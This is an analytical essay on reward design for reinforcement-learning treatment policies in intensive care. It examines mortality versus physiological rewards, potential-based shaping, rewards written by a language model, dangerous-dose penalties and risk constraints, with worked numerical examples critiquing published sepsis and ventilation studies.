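In a worked example, survivors leave after ten steps under either of two treatments. Under the first, half the patients die, all one step after the decision. Under the second, deaths occur 18 steps after it. The best policy chooses the second treatment even if 54 percent of patients die, so four more patients in every hundred would die in exchange for delaying deaths by less than three days.

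Giving death a reward of 0 removes the benefit of delaying it, but another distortion remains because earlier survival is still worth more. A treatment that 90 percent of patients survive, with stays of 18 steps, has a value of 75.1. A treatment that 80 percent survive, with stays of four steps, has a value of 76.8 and would be preferred. There may be good reasons to prefer short stays, but a designer who rewards survival alone presumably did not intend to accept ten more deaths per hundred patients to shorten them. A discount factor of 1 removes both distortions.

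### Which deaths count

A designer who rewards only survival still has to choose when to check whether the patient is alive. In the AI Clinician's Boston data, measured mortality varies by a factor of more than two depending on that choice. The last column is a worked example without discounting.

| Deaths counted | Mortality | Value of the doctors' policy |
|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | 7.4% | 85.2 |
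| In the hospital | 11.3% | 77.4 |
| Within 90 days | 18.9% | 62.2 |

About 40 percent of the patients who died within 90 days did so after leaving the hospital. A reward based on hospital deaths counts each of these patients as a full success. Counting deaths up to 90 days is closer to what patients want, but it also includes deaths that the fluids and vasopressors given in the first few days may not have influenced. The AI Clinician learned its policy from 90-day deaths but was tested on hospital deaths, because the other hospitals' records did not extend to 90 days. The AI Clinician paper reports that the model also performed well in the Boston data when trained on hospital deaths.

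### Deaths after doctors stop trying to prevent them

Doctors sometimes withdraw treatment because it has become futile or the family asks them to. The records then show a vasopressor dose of zero followed by death. An algorithm that maximizes survival counts this as a failed attempt to save the patient, so it overestimates the danger of stopping the drug in patients who are recovering.

Komorowski and colleagues recognized this problem and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data, and died within the next 24 hours. However, this rule selects patients partly by outcome. Suppose that doctors stop vasopressors in 100 patients near the end of their records. Ninety recover, six die because doctors have withdrawn care, and four die because doctors stopped the drug too soon. Mortality is 4.3 percent among the 94 patients whom doctors were trying to save,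 but an analysis of all 100 would put it at 10 percent. If all ten died within 24 hours, the exclusion rule would remove them and put mortality at zero. An algorithm could then not learn from the four avoidable deaths that stopping early is dangerous.

Documented decisions to limit care would separate the two groups better, but the dose alone rarely shows why doctors chose it. Jeter and colleagues described a patient whose blood pressure stayed near 50 for more than ten hours while doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues replied that something outside the data probably explained this and that the patient perhaps should have been excluded.

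### Survivors who are not well

A patient who leaves the hospital with severe brain damage earns the same 100 points as one who recovers fully. The reward also leaves out pain, cost and length of stay, except incidentally through discounting. If two treatments have the same risk of death, the reward doesn't favor the gentler one.

A designer can respond by rewarding disability separately, as Rhee does for stroke patients, but then the sizes of the rewards matter again. Suppose 70 percent of patients recover fully under one treatment and 30 percent die. Under another, 50 percent recover fully, 30 percent survive with severe disability and 20 percent die. A reward for survival alone favors the second treatment, because 80 percent survive rather than 70. If full recovery earns 100 points and death earns 0, the second treatment is better only if survival with severe disability earns more than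 about 67. Supporters of a survival-only reward can fairly answer that their approach doesn't require anyone to defend such a number. But giving survival with severe disability the same 100 points as full recovery is also a value judgment, and many patients would disagree with it.

### One outcome for many decisions

Even if survival were the right goal, it is a difficult signal to learn from. The AI Clinician's training data covered 13,666 patients and about 197,000 decisions, estimated from the average length of stay. Each patient contributes one outcome, which comes after all the treatments. Gottesman and colleagues point out that researchers can often use such data to judge only a whole series of decisions, not a single dose. Riachi and colleagues add that rare rewards increase the number of patients an algorithm needs and make off-policy estimates less precise. *medR* also includes a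 test of mortality as a reward.

Chance adds to the difficulty, because some patients die after excellent care and others survive mistakes. Those 197,000 decisions average about ten for each combination of the 750 states and 25 treatments. If the true risk of death is 20 percent, none of ten patients will die about 11 percent of the time, and at least four will die about 12 percent of the time. The same treatment could therefore appear to be worth 100 or 20 on the scale from −100 to 100. Algorithms reduce this noise by using the estimated value of the next state, which combines the outcomes of many patients who passed through it. More data would reduce the noise further but would not reduce any confounding.

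Jeter and colleagues emphasized short-term goals, such as keeping blood pressure above the recommended 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that avoiding low pressure matters but replied that the best target is uncertain and probably varies between patients. Another response keeps survival as the only goal and uses more of the records' information about it.

Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, does this by estimating the hazard, the probability that a patient in a given state and on a given treatment will die during the next step. The value of a treatment is the probability that the patient will leave intensive care alive:

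value now = (1 − hazard) × expected best value in the next state

The value is 1 when the patient leaves intensive care and 0 at death. For a patient whose risk of dying is 1, 2 and 0.5 percent over three successive steps and who then leaves, the value is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995, or 96.5 percent. The probability of surviving each step replaces the discount factor, so postponing a certain death does not raise the value. The goal is the same as in ordinary Q-learning with a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for death and no discounting. The method adds an estimate of risk at every step, which gives the algorithm information long before the final outcome.

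This approach depends on the hazard estimates. Nanayakkara used hourly data from 18,472 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, 1,828 of whom died, so only 0.07 percent of the recorded hours were followed by a death. At that hourly hazard, a patient has a 91 percent chance of surviving an average stay of 140 hours. If the model estimated the hazard at 1 percent, the chance would fall to 24 percent. Nanayakkara deliberately trained the hazard model on a sample with far more deaths than the real data. This tends to inflate hazard estimates, and the paper describes no correction.

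The formula can also count deaths twice. It gives a true probability only if the average over next states is limited to patients who survive the step. If the average includes deaths, with a value of 0, a one-step risk of 10 percent gives 0.81 instead of 0.90. Nanayakkara's training procedure multiplies by the survival probability and also sets the value at recorded deaths to 0, so the learned values may be too low.

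In the experiment, the new values distinguished survivors from non-survivors more clearly than values learned from the ordinary rewards of +1 and −1. Even for patients within 24 hours of death, the ordinary method's median value was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since the new method includes a model trained to predict death. Nanayakkara cautions that a method can overestimate every value and still rank treatments correctly, and does not claim the new policy is better.

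The new policy's recommendations are a reason for caution. It gave neither fluids nor vasopressors in 60 percent of states, compared with 28 percent for the doctors. As patients approached death, it also recommended vasopressors less often, much as doctors did, while the ordinary method recommended them more often. Earlier work had suggested that doctors cut back because families had asked them to stop, but the algorithm had no information about such requests. Nanayakkara does not settle on a cause. Confounding is possible, because if the patients most likely to die in the next hour are also the ones on vasopressors, the hazard model may attribute some of their risk to the drug.

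## The view that physiology should be rewarded along the way

One outcome per stay rarely shows which decision helped, so supporters of intermediate rewards would add a signal at every step, such as a few points when lactate falls. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) used records of 15,415 patients with more than 186,000 transitions, so a reward at every step provided about 12 times as many signals as one outcome per patient.

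Treatment effects on physiology are also easier to detect than effects on mortality. In an invented example, one treatment lowers lactate by 0.3 mmol/L more than another over four hours, and the change varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1.5 mmol/L. About 390 patients per treatment would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. Detecting the half-point difference in mortality in the ventilator example required 7,700.

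Clinicians also rely on these signals, checking blood pressure, lactate and urine output within hours of a decision and adjusting the next dose. But improving these measurements does not always improve survival, so rewarding those improvements can change which treatment counts as best as well as how quickly an algorithm finds it.

### The SOFA and lactate reward

The best-known intermediate reward for sepsis comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They used 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, four-hour steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A patient's course ends with +15 for survival or −15 for death. Every earlier step earns the sum of three terms:

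- −0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed
- −0.125 × (new SOFA − old SOFA)
- −2 × tanh(new lactate − old lactate)

Tanh is close to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. A one-step fall in lactate of 0.5 therefore earns 0.92 points, a fall of 1 earns 1.52, a fall of 2 earns 1.93 and a fall of 4 earns 2.00. Rises of the same size lose the same number of points. Raghu and colleagues chose this form because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change, and they did not want intermediate rewards to outweigh the final one.

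The patient whose stay opened the first section had SOFA scores of 9, 9, 8 and 6, which earn −0.025 + 0.125 + 0.25, or 0.35 points. Her lactate fell from 4.2 to 3.6, 2.3 and 1.6, which earns 1.07 + 1.72 + 1.21, or 4.01 points. Lactate contributes more than 11 times as much as the score that summarizes six organ systems. A one-point fall in lactate within one step offsets a 12-point rise in SOFA. Survival earns 30 points more than death, which is equivalent to 240 one-point falls in SOFA but only about 20 one-point falls in lactate.

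Raghu and colleagues write that their reward penalizes high SOFA scores, but the formula does this only weakly. A patient whose score stays at 20 loses 0.025 points per step, the same as one whose score stays at 1.

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), a companion paper, suggests that such policies could reduce hospital mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 percent, from a baseline of 13.7 percent. If these are percentage points, even the larger reduction is worth only 1.1 reward points, less than a one-point fall in lactate. Raghu and colleagues caution that their value estimates may be unreliable. They relied more on comparing the doses doctors gave with those the policy recommended. Among patients with SOFA scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when the two matched. Above 15 this pattern disappeared, probably because there were few such patients. As with the AI Clinician,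 the pattern could reflect how sick the patients were.

Other researchers have reused the formula. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) keeps the same form and the same ±15, and *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) keeps the constants but counts deaths within 90 days. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts a full point for each one-point rise in SOFA, subtracts 0.1 times a SOFA score at every step, and uses ±25 at the end. The gap between survival and death then equals 50 points of SOFA change instead of 240. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) treats one-step and two-step changes in SOFA and lactate as four separate signals.

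Another problem with using the SOFA score as a reward is that treatment can change it directly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also bases its sepsis reward on SOFA, points out that the cardiovascular part of the score depends on the vasopressor dose. In the original score, a mean blood pressure below 70 mmHg counts as 1 point without vasopressors, while any patient on norepinephrine gets at least 3. Starting a low dose in a patient with low blood pressure therefore raises the score by 2 before the drug has had any effect. This lowers the 2017 reward by 0.25, equivalent to 0.8 percentage points of mortality. In the 2022 version, the change in score alone lowers the reward by 2, equivalent to 4 percentage points. Stopping the drug restores the lost reward, even if the patient still needs it.

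### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer may want intermediate rewards only as hints, without changing what counts as a good outcome. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe for this purpose. The designer first assigns each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, for instance a higher number for a healthier patient. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ must then be

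F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a stay of three steps, the discounted sum of these added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel, as they would for any number of steps. If the designer sets the potential to 0 when the stay ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on how sick the patient was at the start. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy does not change.

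The next table is a worked example for three patients who start with a SOFA score of 9. The potential is −0.125 times the score, and there is no discounting.

| Course of SOFA score | Added rewards before the end | Added reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, leaves | +0.375 | +0.750 | 1.125 |
| 9, 12, 6, leaves | −0.375, +0.750 | +0.750 | 1.125 |
| 9, 12, 15, dies | −0.375, −0.375 | +1.875 | 1.125 |

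The patient who dies receives the largest added reward at the end, but this only repays the points she lost while getting worse. The separate reward for survival or death is unaffected. Removing these final rewards would give survivors with lower final scores a small advantage.

The SOFA-change term of Raghu and colleagues does nearly this. It adds up to −0.125 times the total change in the score, so the first two patients earn 0.375 points and the third loses 0.75. This widens the gap between survival and death from 30 to about 31. Temporary rises and falls in the score still cancel, apart from a small effect of discounting, but the penalty for an unchanged score does not. A patient whose score rises by 1 and then falls by 1 therefore earns 0.05 points more than one whose score stays the same for both steps, a difference equivalent to less than 0.2 percentage points of mortality.

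*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about how states and treatments are connected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the transformations that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

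A potential can still affect learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that adding these rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values instead. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how well each patient will do. Updates correct a poor guess when data are plentiful. In offline data, however, updates to a table of Q-values would never correct the guess for a treatment that doctors did not use, so an overly optimistic potential could make that treatment look attractive.

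Potential-based rewards can speed up learning, but they leave the trade-offs in the terminal reward unchanged, so they suit only a designer who agrees with that reward. A designer who thinks survival alone is the wrong goal, for example because a day with failing kidneys is bad in itself, has to add a reward that changes the best policy and justify its size.

### A loop in the lactate term

The lactate term does not have the required form, because it applies tanh to each change separately. This example uses Raghu and colleagues' constants, but the calculation is not theirs and ignores discounting. A patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four.

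| Step | Lactate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 6 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 6 → 5 | +1.52 |
| 3 | 5 → 4 | +1.52 |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | +1.52 |
| 5 | 3 → 2 | +1.52 |
| Total | back at 2 | +4.1 |

The patient is back where she started but has gained 4.1 points. Survival and death differ by 30 points, so this gain equals the reward for lowering the risk of death by almost 14 percentage points. Discounting at 0.99 per step lowers the gain only to 3.9. The cap on each step keeps any single lactate reward small compared with the ±15 for survival or death, as Raghu and colleagues intended, but it doesn't limit the sum.

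The reward favors slow recovery, which is a more realistic problem than a policy raising a patient's lactate to collect points. No doctor would do that, and a policy that can only choose doses of fluid and vasopressor has limited means of doing so. If one treatment brings lactate from 6 to 2 in four hours and another takes 16 hours, the first earns 2.0 points and the second 6.1. The slower treatment would still have the higher expected reward if it raised the risk of death by 13 percentage points.

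The size of this effect also depends on the length of the time steps. If lactate falls from 6 to 2 over four hours, the recovery earns 2.0 points with a single four-hour step but can earn 6.1 with one-hour steps. A designer who wants a cap could avoid both problems by applying tanh to the lactate level and using the result as a potential. Further increases at high lactate would still add little to the penalty, but a rise and a return to the same level would cancel.

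### Predicted risk of death as a reward

Choosing weights for SOFA and lactate becomes unnecessary if a model combines all measurements into one estimate of risk. Peng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each patient's probability of death from the current measurements. They then rewarded a fall in the log-odds of death:

reward = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p′ / (1 − p′)]

Here p is the predicted risk before the step and p′ is the predicted risk after it. The reward uses log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. Across all transitions, the rewards lay between −3 and 3.

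These rewards are differences, so their intermediate terms cancel when summed, as with potential-based rewards. But there is no separate reward for survival, so without discounting, the total reward is the predicted risk at the start minus the predicted risk at the end, both in log-odds. The policy is therefore trained to reach a low predicted risk in the last window of the record, whether or not the patient lives. Peng and colleagues chose this design because they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself.

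The log-odds scale also gives similar rewards to changes that prevent very different numbers of deaths. For example, lowering a patient's risk from 20 to 10 percent earns 0.81 points and lowering it from 2 to 1 percent earns 0.70, although the first change prevents ten times as many deaths. The reward can even be higher for a treatment that leads to more deaths. Suppose all patients start at a risk of 20 percent. One treatment lowers everyone's risk to 10 percent and earns 0.81. Another lowers the risk to 1 percent for half the patients and raises it to 50 percent for the rest. It earns 0.91 on average, although 25.5 percent of its patients would die. Rewarding the fall in p itself would rank the two treatments correctly, provided the predictions were right.

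The predictions also depend on past treatment, because the network learned how often patients with given measurements died under doctors' usual care. Suppose nearly all patients with a certain combination of blood pressure and lactate received vasopressors and 5 percent died, but 30 percent would have died without the drugs. The network would predict a 5 percent risk of death for this state, and a policy that brought patients into it and then withheld vasopressors would still be rewarded based on that figure. Later measurements would reveal some of the harm, but not any that appears after the record ends.

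The network was right 73.1 percent of the time on test data. In the whole group, 88 percent of patients survived, so always predicting survival would have been more accurate if the test data had the same survival rate. The estimated returns are also hard to reconcile with this accuracy. Peng and colleagues report 3.76 for the doctors and up to 5.72 for their best policy, which combines two learned policies. Before discounting, a return of 3.76 means that the predicted odds of death fall by a factor of about 43 over an average stay, such as from 50 percent to 2.3 percent. A return of 5.72 would mean a factor of about 300.

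One of the two component policies, a neural network trained on this reward, chose the highest dose of both drugs 3.8 times as often as doctors did. Peng and colleagues say errors in the network's estimates may explain such recommendations, and they urge careful clinical judgment. They limited the policy to treatments that doctors chose more than 1 percent of the time for similar patients.

### Ventilator-free days and safe ranges

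Researchers on mechanical ventilation have tried to reward physiology alongside a large reward for survival. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to improve 90-day survival and added an intermediate reward for improving vital signs. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, argue that such combinations are hard to balance, because a large terminal reward overwhelms the reward for vital signs and a small one has little effect. They also argue that mortality is a poor measure of ventilation because it depends heavily on the underlying disease.

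Their alternative has three parts, which they add up for every hour on the ventilator. The first is the weighted share of seven measurements that lie within a safe range:

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3 to 7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 55 to 80 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation in arterial blood (%) | 88 to 96 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation from a skin sensor (%) | 88 to 96 | 2 |
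| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 28 to 55 | 2 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 60 to 109 | 1 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70 to 109 | 1 |

The second part subtracts 1 point per hour, so that a policy cannot gain by keeping a patient on the ventilator to collect points for safe measurements. The third is based on ventilator-free days, a common outcome in clinical trials. A survivor who needs the ventilator for 4 of the first 28 days has 24 ventilator-free days, and a patient who dies on the ventilator has none. Yousuf and colleagues divide this number by 28, multiply it by an adjustable weight and award the result every hour.

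The three oxygen measurements carry 6 of the 12 weight units. A patient with a saturation of 97 percent and an arterial oxygen pressure of 90 mmHg therefore loses half of the range reward. Too much oxygen can be harmful, but the reward is the same whether a patient reaches these values on a high concentration of oxygen or on almost none.

Awarding ventilator-free days every hour also weakens the incentive to shorten ventilation. If all seven measurements are in range, the first part adds 1 point and the second subtracts it, leaving only the third. The table shows a worked example for a surviving patient with all seven in range and the adjustable weight set to 1.

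| Days on the ventilator | Ventilator-free days | Reward per hour | Total | Total with γ = 0.99 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 0.93 | 45 | 36 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.75 | 126 | 61 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.50 | 168 | 48 |
| 21 | 7 | 0.25 | 126 | 25 |

A week on the ventilator earns more reward than two days, with or without discounting. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that an hourly reward normally favors longer stays, but argue that theirs does not because ventilator-free days fall to zero as ventilation approaches the 28-day limit. In this example, that decline discourages only very long stays. The hourly deduction should keep the reward from favoring longer stays for patients with several measurements out of range, and the average return under doctors' care was negative, at −8.83. The policy sets only the ventilator's controls, so doctors would still decide when to take the patient off it.

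The gap between survival and death is no longer fixed either. A patient who dies on the ventilator earns nothing from the third part, so in the table's undiscounted example the gap is 45 points after two days and 126 after seven. The penalty is smaller for deaths after the ventilator comes off. A patient who leaves the ventilator on day 4 and dies on day 20 is credited with 16 ventilator-free days, two-thirds of a survivor's total. Other definitions of ventilator-free days would give this patient zero.

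Yousuf and colleagues tested their reward on 12,572 patients from three databases. For each reward, they measured how strongly a stay's average Q-value correlated with the range reward and with time on the ventilator.

| Reward used for learning | Correlation with range reward | Correlation with time on ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Mortality (±100) | −0.04 | −0.31 |
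| Mortality and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

The last row supports their point about balance, since adding safe ranges made almost no difference when the gap between the rewards for survival and death was 200. The correlation of 0.37 is less impressive, because this algorithm was partly maximizing the range reward. Their main objective was shorter ventilation, and the three rewards are practically equal on that measure.

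The paper's final version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in March 2026. In it, Yousuf and colleagues select the reward by multi-objective optimization, which searches for a good balance between several goals. They report that this takes the clinical objectives into account more evenly, but someone still has to decide whether an even balance is the right one.

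### Potential functions written by a language model

*medR* hands much of the design work to a language model. The model first receives summary statistics for each measurement and picks the ones that matter most for the disease. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the measurements with enough votes and have clinicians check them. The model then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code. All of them have the form

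reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − cost of treatment

The potential Φ is higher when measurements are close to healthy values. It gives less weight to old measurements, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's current condition. It also shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage long stays.

The researchers leave mortality out of the reward and use it to choose among the candidate rewards. They check whether patients with higher total rewards survived more often and had stable SOFA scores. In two other checks, they prefer candidates that give higher rewards to patients with recent measurements and to patients who improved on low doses.

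The stability check, at least as printed in the paper, is flawed because it gives credit for every hour in which the SOFA score is close to its value at admission. A patient therefore loses credit for improving as well as for declining. A patient who dies with an unchanged score gets the same total (0 for survival and 1 for stability) as one who survives and improves immediately (1 for survival and 0 for stability).

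Like Peng and colleagues' reward, this one has no terminal reward apart from the potential. The paper's proof shows that the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the discounted potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first, minus the cost of all treatments. The penalty for a death therefore depends only on the patient's final measurements.

The penalty for treatment can easily outweigh the reward for better physiology. In the paper's sample reward for sepsis, the potential runs from 0 to 1, with a third of it based on physiology and another third on how recent the measurements are. Each hour at the middle dose level of both drugs subtracts 0.25 points. In a worked example, two such hours subtract 0.5 points, more than the 0.33 that the greatest possible improvement in physiology could add. A policy that maximized this reward would rarely treat anyone, although the learning algorithm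 limits this effect by staying close to what doctors did. The paper reports that its policies use lower doses than policies trained on standard rewards and presents this as a sign of efficiency. If its other rewards have similar constants, the lower doses may simply reflect the penalty for treatment.

The language model also did not fully follow the instruction to exclude measurements that a policy could manipulate because they closely track treatment. The sample reward for sepsis includes the SOFA score, which rises with the vasopressor dose.

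### Do mortality rewards perform worst?

*medR* concludes that rewarding stabilization is more reliable than rewarding survival. It compares several rewards by training policies for sepsis, ventilation and renal replacement therapy, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys. The mortality reward was +100 or −100 at the end of intensive care. In this table, higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

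| Reward used for learning | Sepsis | Ventilation | Renal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' own treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Mortality | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Physiology and mortality | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The policy trained on the mortality reward scores lowest of the learned policies for sepsis and ventilation. For renal replacement it comes second, with a score close to that of the best version of medR, and the confidence intervals are so wide that the order means little. The claim therefore holds for two of the three tasks on this measure.

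But the scores are off-policy estimates of how much a policy would earn under another reward function, not measures of survival. A different language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote that function for the evaluation. Using a separate model prevents the researchers from grading medR with its own formula, but it does not ensure that the new formula measures what patients need. If the formula mainly rewards good physiology, policies trained on physiology will score better than a policy trained to prevent deaths.

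The other measure is how often a policy chose the same treatment as the doctors of patients who survived. For sepsis, the mortality policy agreed with them 25.4 percent of the time and the medR policy 27.7 percent. A policy trained on a reward in which a language model divided ±15 points among the steps agreed slightly less often than the mortality policy, at 24.8 percent. For ventilation, the differences are small compared with the variation between results. Agreement also fits poorly with the first measure, because the doctors' own treatment would agree with itself completely but has the lowest score on the first measure in every column of the table.

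These results are consistent with the argument that a reward at the end of a stay is hard to learn from, but equally consistent with a mortality policy that gives up some physiological stability for better survival. The researchers knew which patients had died, so they could also have estimated survival under each policy, although with hourly steps the estimate might have depended on very few patients.

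## The view that catastrophes should be kept out of the weighted sum

When death is one term in a weighted sum, some number of ventilator days or lactate points always offsets a death. Critics argue that no such number is defensible, because a designer has no good reason to pick 400 ventilator days per death over 1,000. They would limit the risk of catastrophe first and pursue other aims within that limit. A limit is also easier to discuss with clinicians, because "no more than 12 deaths per 1,000 patients" describes an outcome. To interpret a penalty of 400 points, clinicians would first have to work out what the other points are worth.

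Researchers have tried to keep catastrophes out of the weighted sum by penalizing specific dangerous treatments, limiting the total risk, identifying states from which death is unavoidable, and ranking survival above all other aims.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

The AI Clinician's original reward depended only on survival, and no fixed rule stopped the system from recommending obviously dangerous doses. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a researcher working on the system's safety identified this as a hazard. Festor, Jia and colleagues then defined four dangerous decisions and counted them in the MIMIC-III records in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

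| Dangerous decision | Patient's condition | Decision points with such patients | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
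| More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 liters of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The researchers subtracted 30 points whenever clinicians in the records had made one of these decisions, then retrained the system. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the policy, so the number does not reflect a judgment about how harmful the decisions are.

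Clinicians made dangerous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2 percent. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 such decisions. The retrained one would have made 18,929, or 12 percent fewer than the clinicians. The clinicians' four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may fall into two categories, or there may be an addition error. With the larger total, the retrained model's reduction would be 16 percent.

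The retrained policy still makes almost 19,000 dangerous recommendations because a penalty only makes them less attractive. A rule that removed the dangerous doses from the options would eliminate these recommendations. Part of the problem may be that the original AI Clinician groups similar patients into clusters and makes the same recommendation for everyone in a cluster, which can include patients with blood pressures on both sides of a threshold.

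This method also leaves death in the weighted sum and adds another term. Suppose survival and death still earn 100 and −100, as in the original reward. Before discounting, the policy would raise the risk of death by up to 15 percentage points to avoid one dangerous decision. A patient who survives after seven such decisions scores −110, which is lower than the −100 for a patient who dies without any.

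That trade would be especially bad if some of the "dangerous" decisions were right. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest clinicians tolerated it because these patients were otherwise fairly well. Other patients may have been dying, with treatment already limited, or may have needed high blood pressure after bleeding around the brain. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. The researchers repeated their comparison with a range of thresholds, and the original AI Clinician made fewer dangerous decisions than clinicians in every category except the third, where the difference was not statistically significant.

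It is unknown whether the penalties save lives. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. The University of York article says the new version maintained its performance in expected survival, but the retrained policy's value includes the new penalties, so it does not measure survival alone. The clinicians' value is also odd because, on a scale from −100 to 100, it would mean that half of their patients died, while 90-day mortality in the original study's Boston data was 18.9 percent.

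A dangerous recommendation harms a patient only if someone acts on it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore studied physicians in a simulated intensive-care ward, where a mannequin served as the patient and an AI system displayed treatment recommendations.

### A limit on the risk of death

A constraint takes death out of the reward. The algorithm maximizes the remaining rewards, but only among policies that keep the expected risk of death below a limit.

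The ventilator example shows how this works. Early removal saves two days and raises the risk of death from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Suppose the designer sets a limit of 1.2 percent on average mortality, and the policy removes the ventilator early in a share x of patients. It saves 2x days per patient, and the limit requires

0.010 + 0.005x ≤ 0.012

The best policy removes the ventilator early in 40 percent of cases, the largest share that meets the limit, and saves 0.8 days per patient.

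An exchange rate still appears in the solution. A standard way to solve such problems is to subtract a multiplier, λ, times the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit:

2x − λ(0.010 + 0.005x − 0.012)

A share x between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if a small change in x leaves this total unchanged. That requires 2 − 0.005λ = 0, or λ = 400, the same value at which the two choices tied in the weighted sum. The multiplier λ is also the number of days saved for each additional death when the limit is raised. An increase of 0.1 percentage points, for example, would save another 0.4 days per patient.

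| Limit on mortality | Share removed early | Days saved per patient | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | no policy meets the limit | – | – |
| 1.2% | 40% | 0.8 | 400 |
| 1.4% | 80% | 1.6 | 400 |
| 1.6% | 100% | 2.0 | 0 |

The designer never chose the multiplier of 400, and it can change abruptly when the patients are more varied. Suppose half the patients are like these and half are from the sicker group, in which early removal raises the risk of death from 10 to 15 percent. If everyone waits, average mortality is 5.5 percent. With a limit of 5.7 percent, the policy removes the ventilator early only in healthier patients, and the multiplier is 400. With a limit of 5.8 percent, the policy removes it early in all of the healthier patients and 2 percent of the sicker ones, and the multiplier drops to 40. A designer choosing between these limits may not realize that one death counts for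 ten times as many ventilator days under the stricter one.

A limit on average risk can also treat identical patients differently. In the 1.2 percent example, chance decides which 40 percent come off the ventilator early. Applying the limit to each patient's own risk would avoid this, but everyone would then have to wait, because 1.5 percent is above the limit.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) apply constraints to sepsis treatment in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They argue that a reward based on the SOFA score encourages recovery but cannot guarantee that every state along the way is safe. Their policy maximizes a reward based on clinical indicators while keeping the expected total of each safety risk, such as low blood pressure, below its own limit. Another constraint limits how often the policy leads to combinations of patient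 state and treatment that the records do not cover.

Their proofs show that, under certain conditions, patients would probably stay within the region the records cover. This makes the estimates more reliable, but patients also die within that region. The algorithm predicts safety costs with models learned from the records, so a policy can meet every limit in the model but exceed some of them in real patients. Yan and colleagues report an estimated mortality 78 percent lower than under clinicians' decisions, which is as hard to believe as the AI Clinician's estimate.

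### Penalties large enough to guarantee safety

A designer could also keep the weighted sum and look for a penalty so large that no other reward can outweigh it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large it must be. In their setup, a catastrophe ends all ordinary rewards, and every later step subtracts C points forever. The best policy always avoids catastrophe if

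C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

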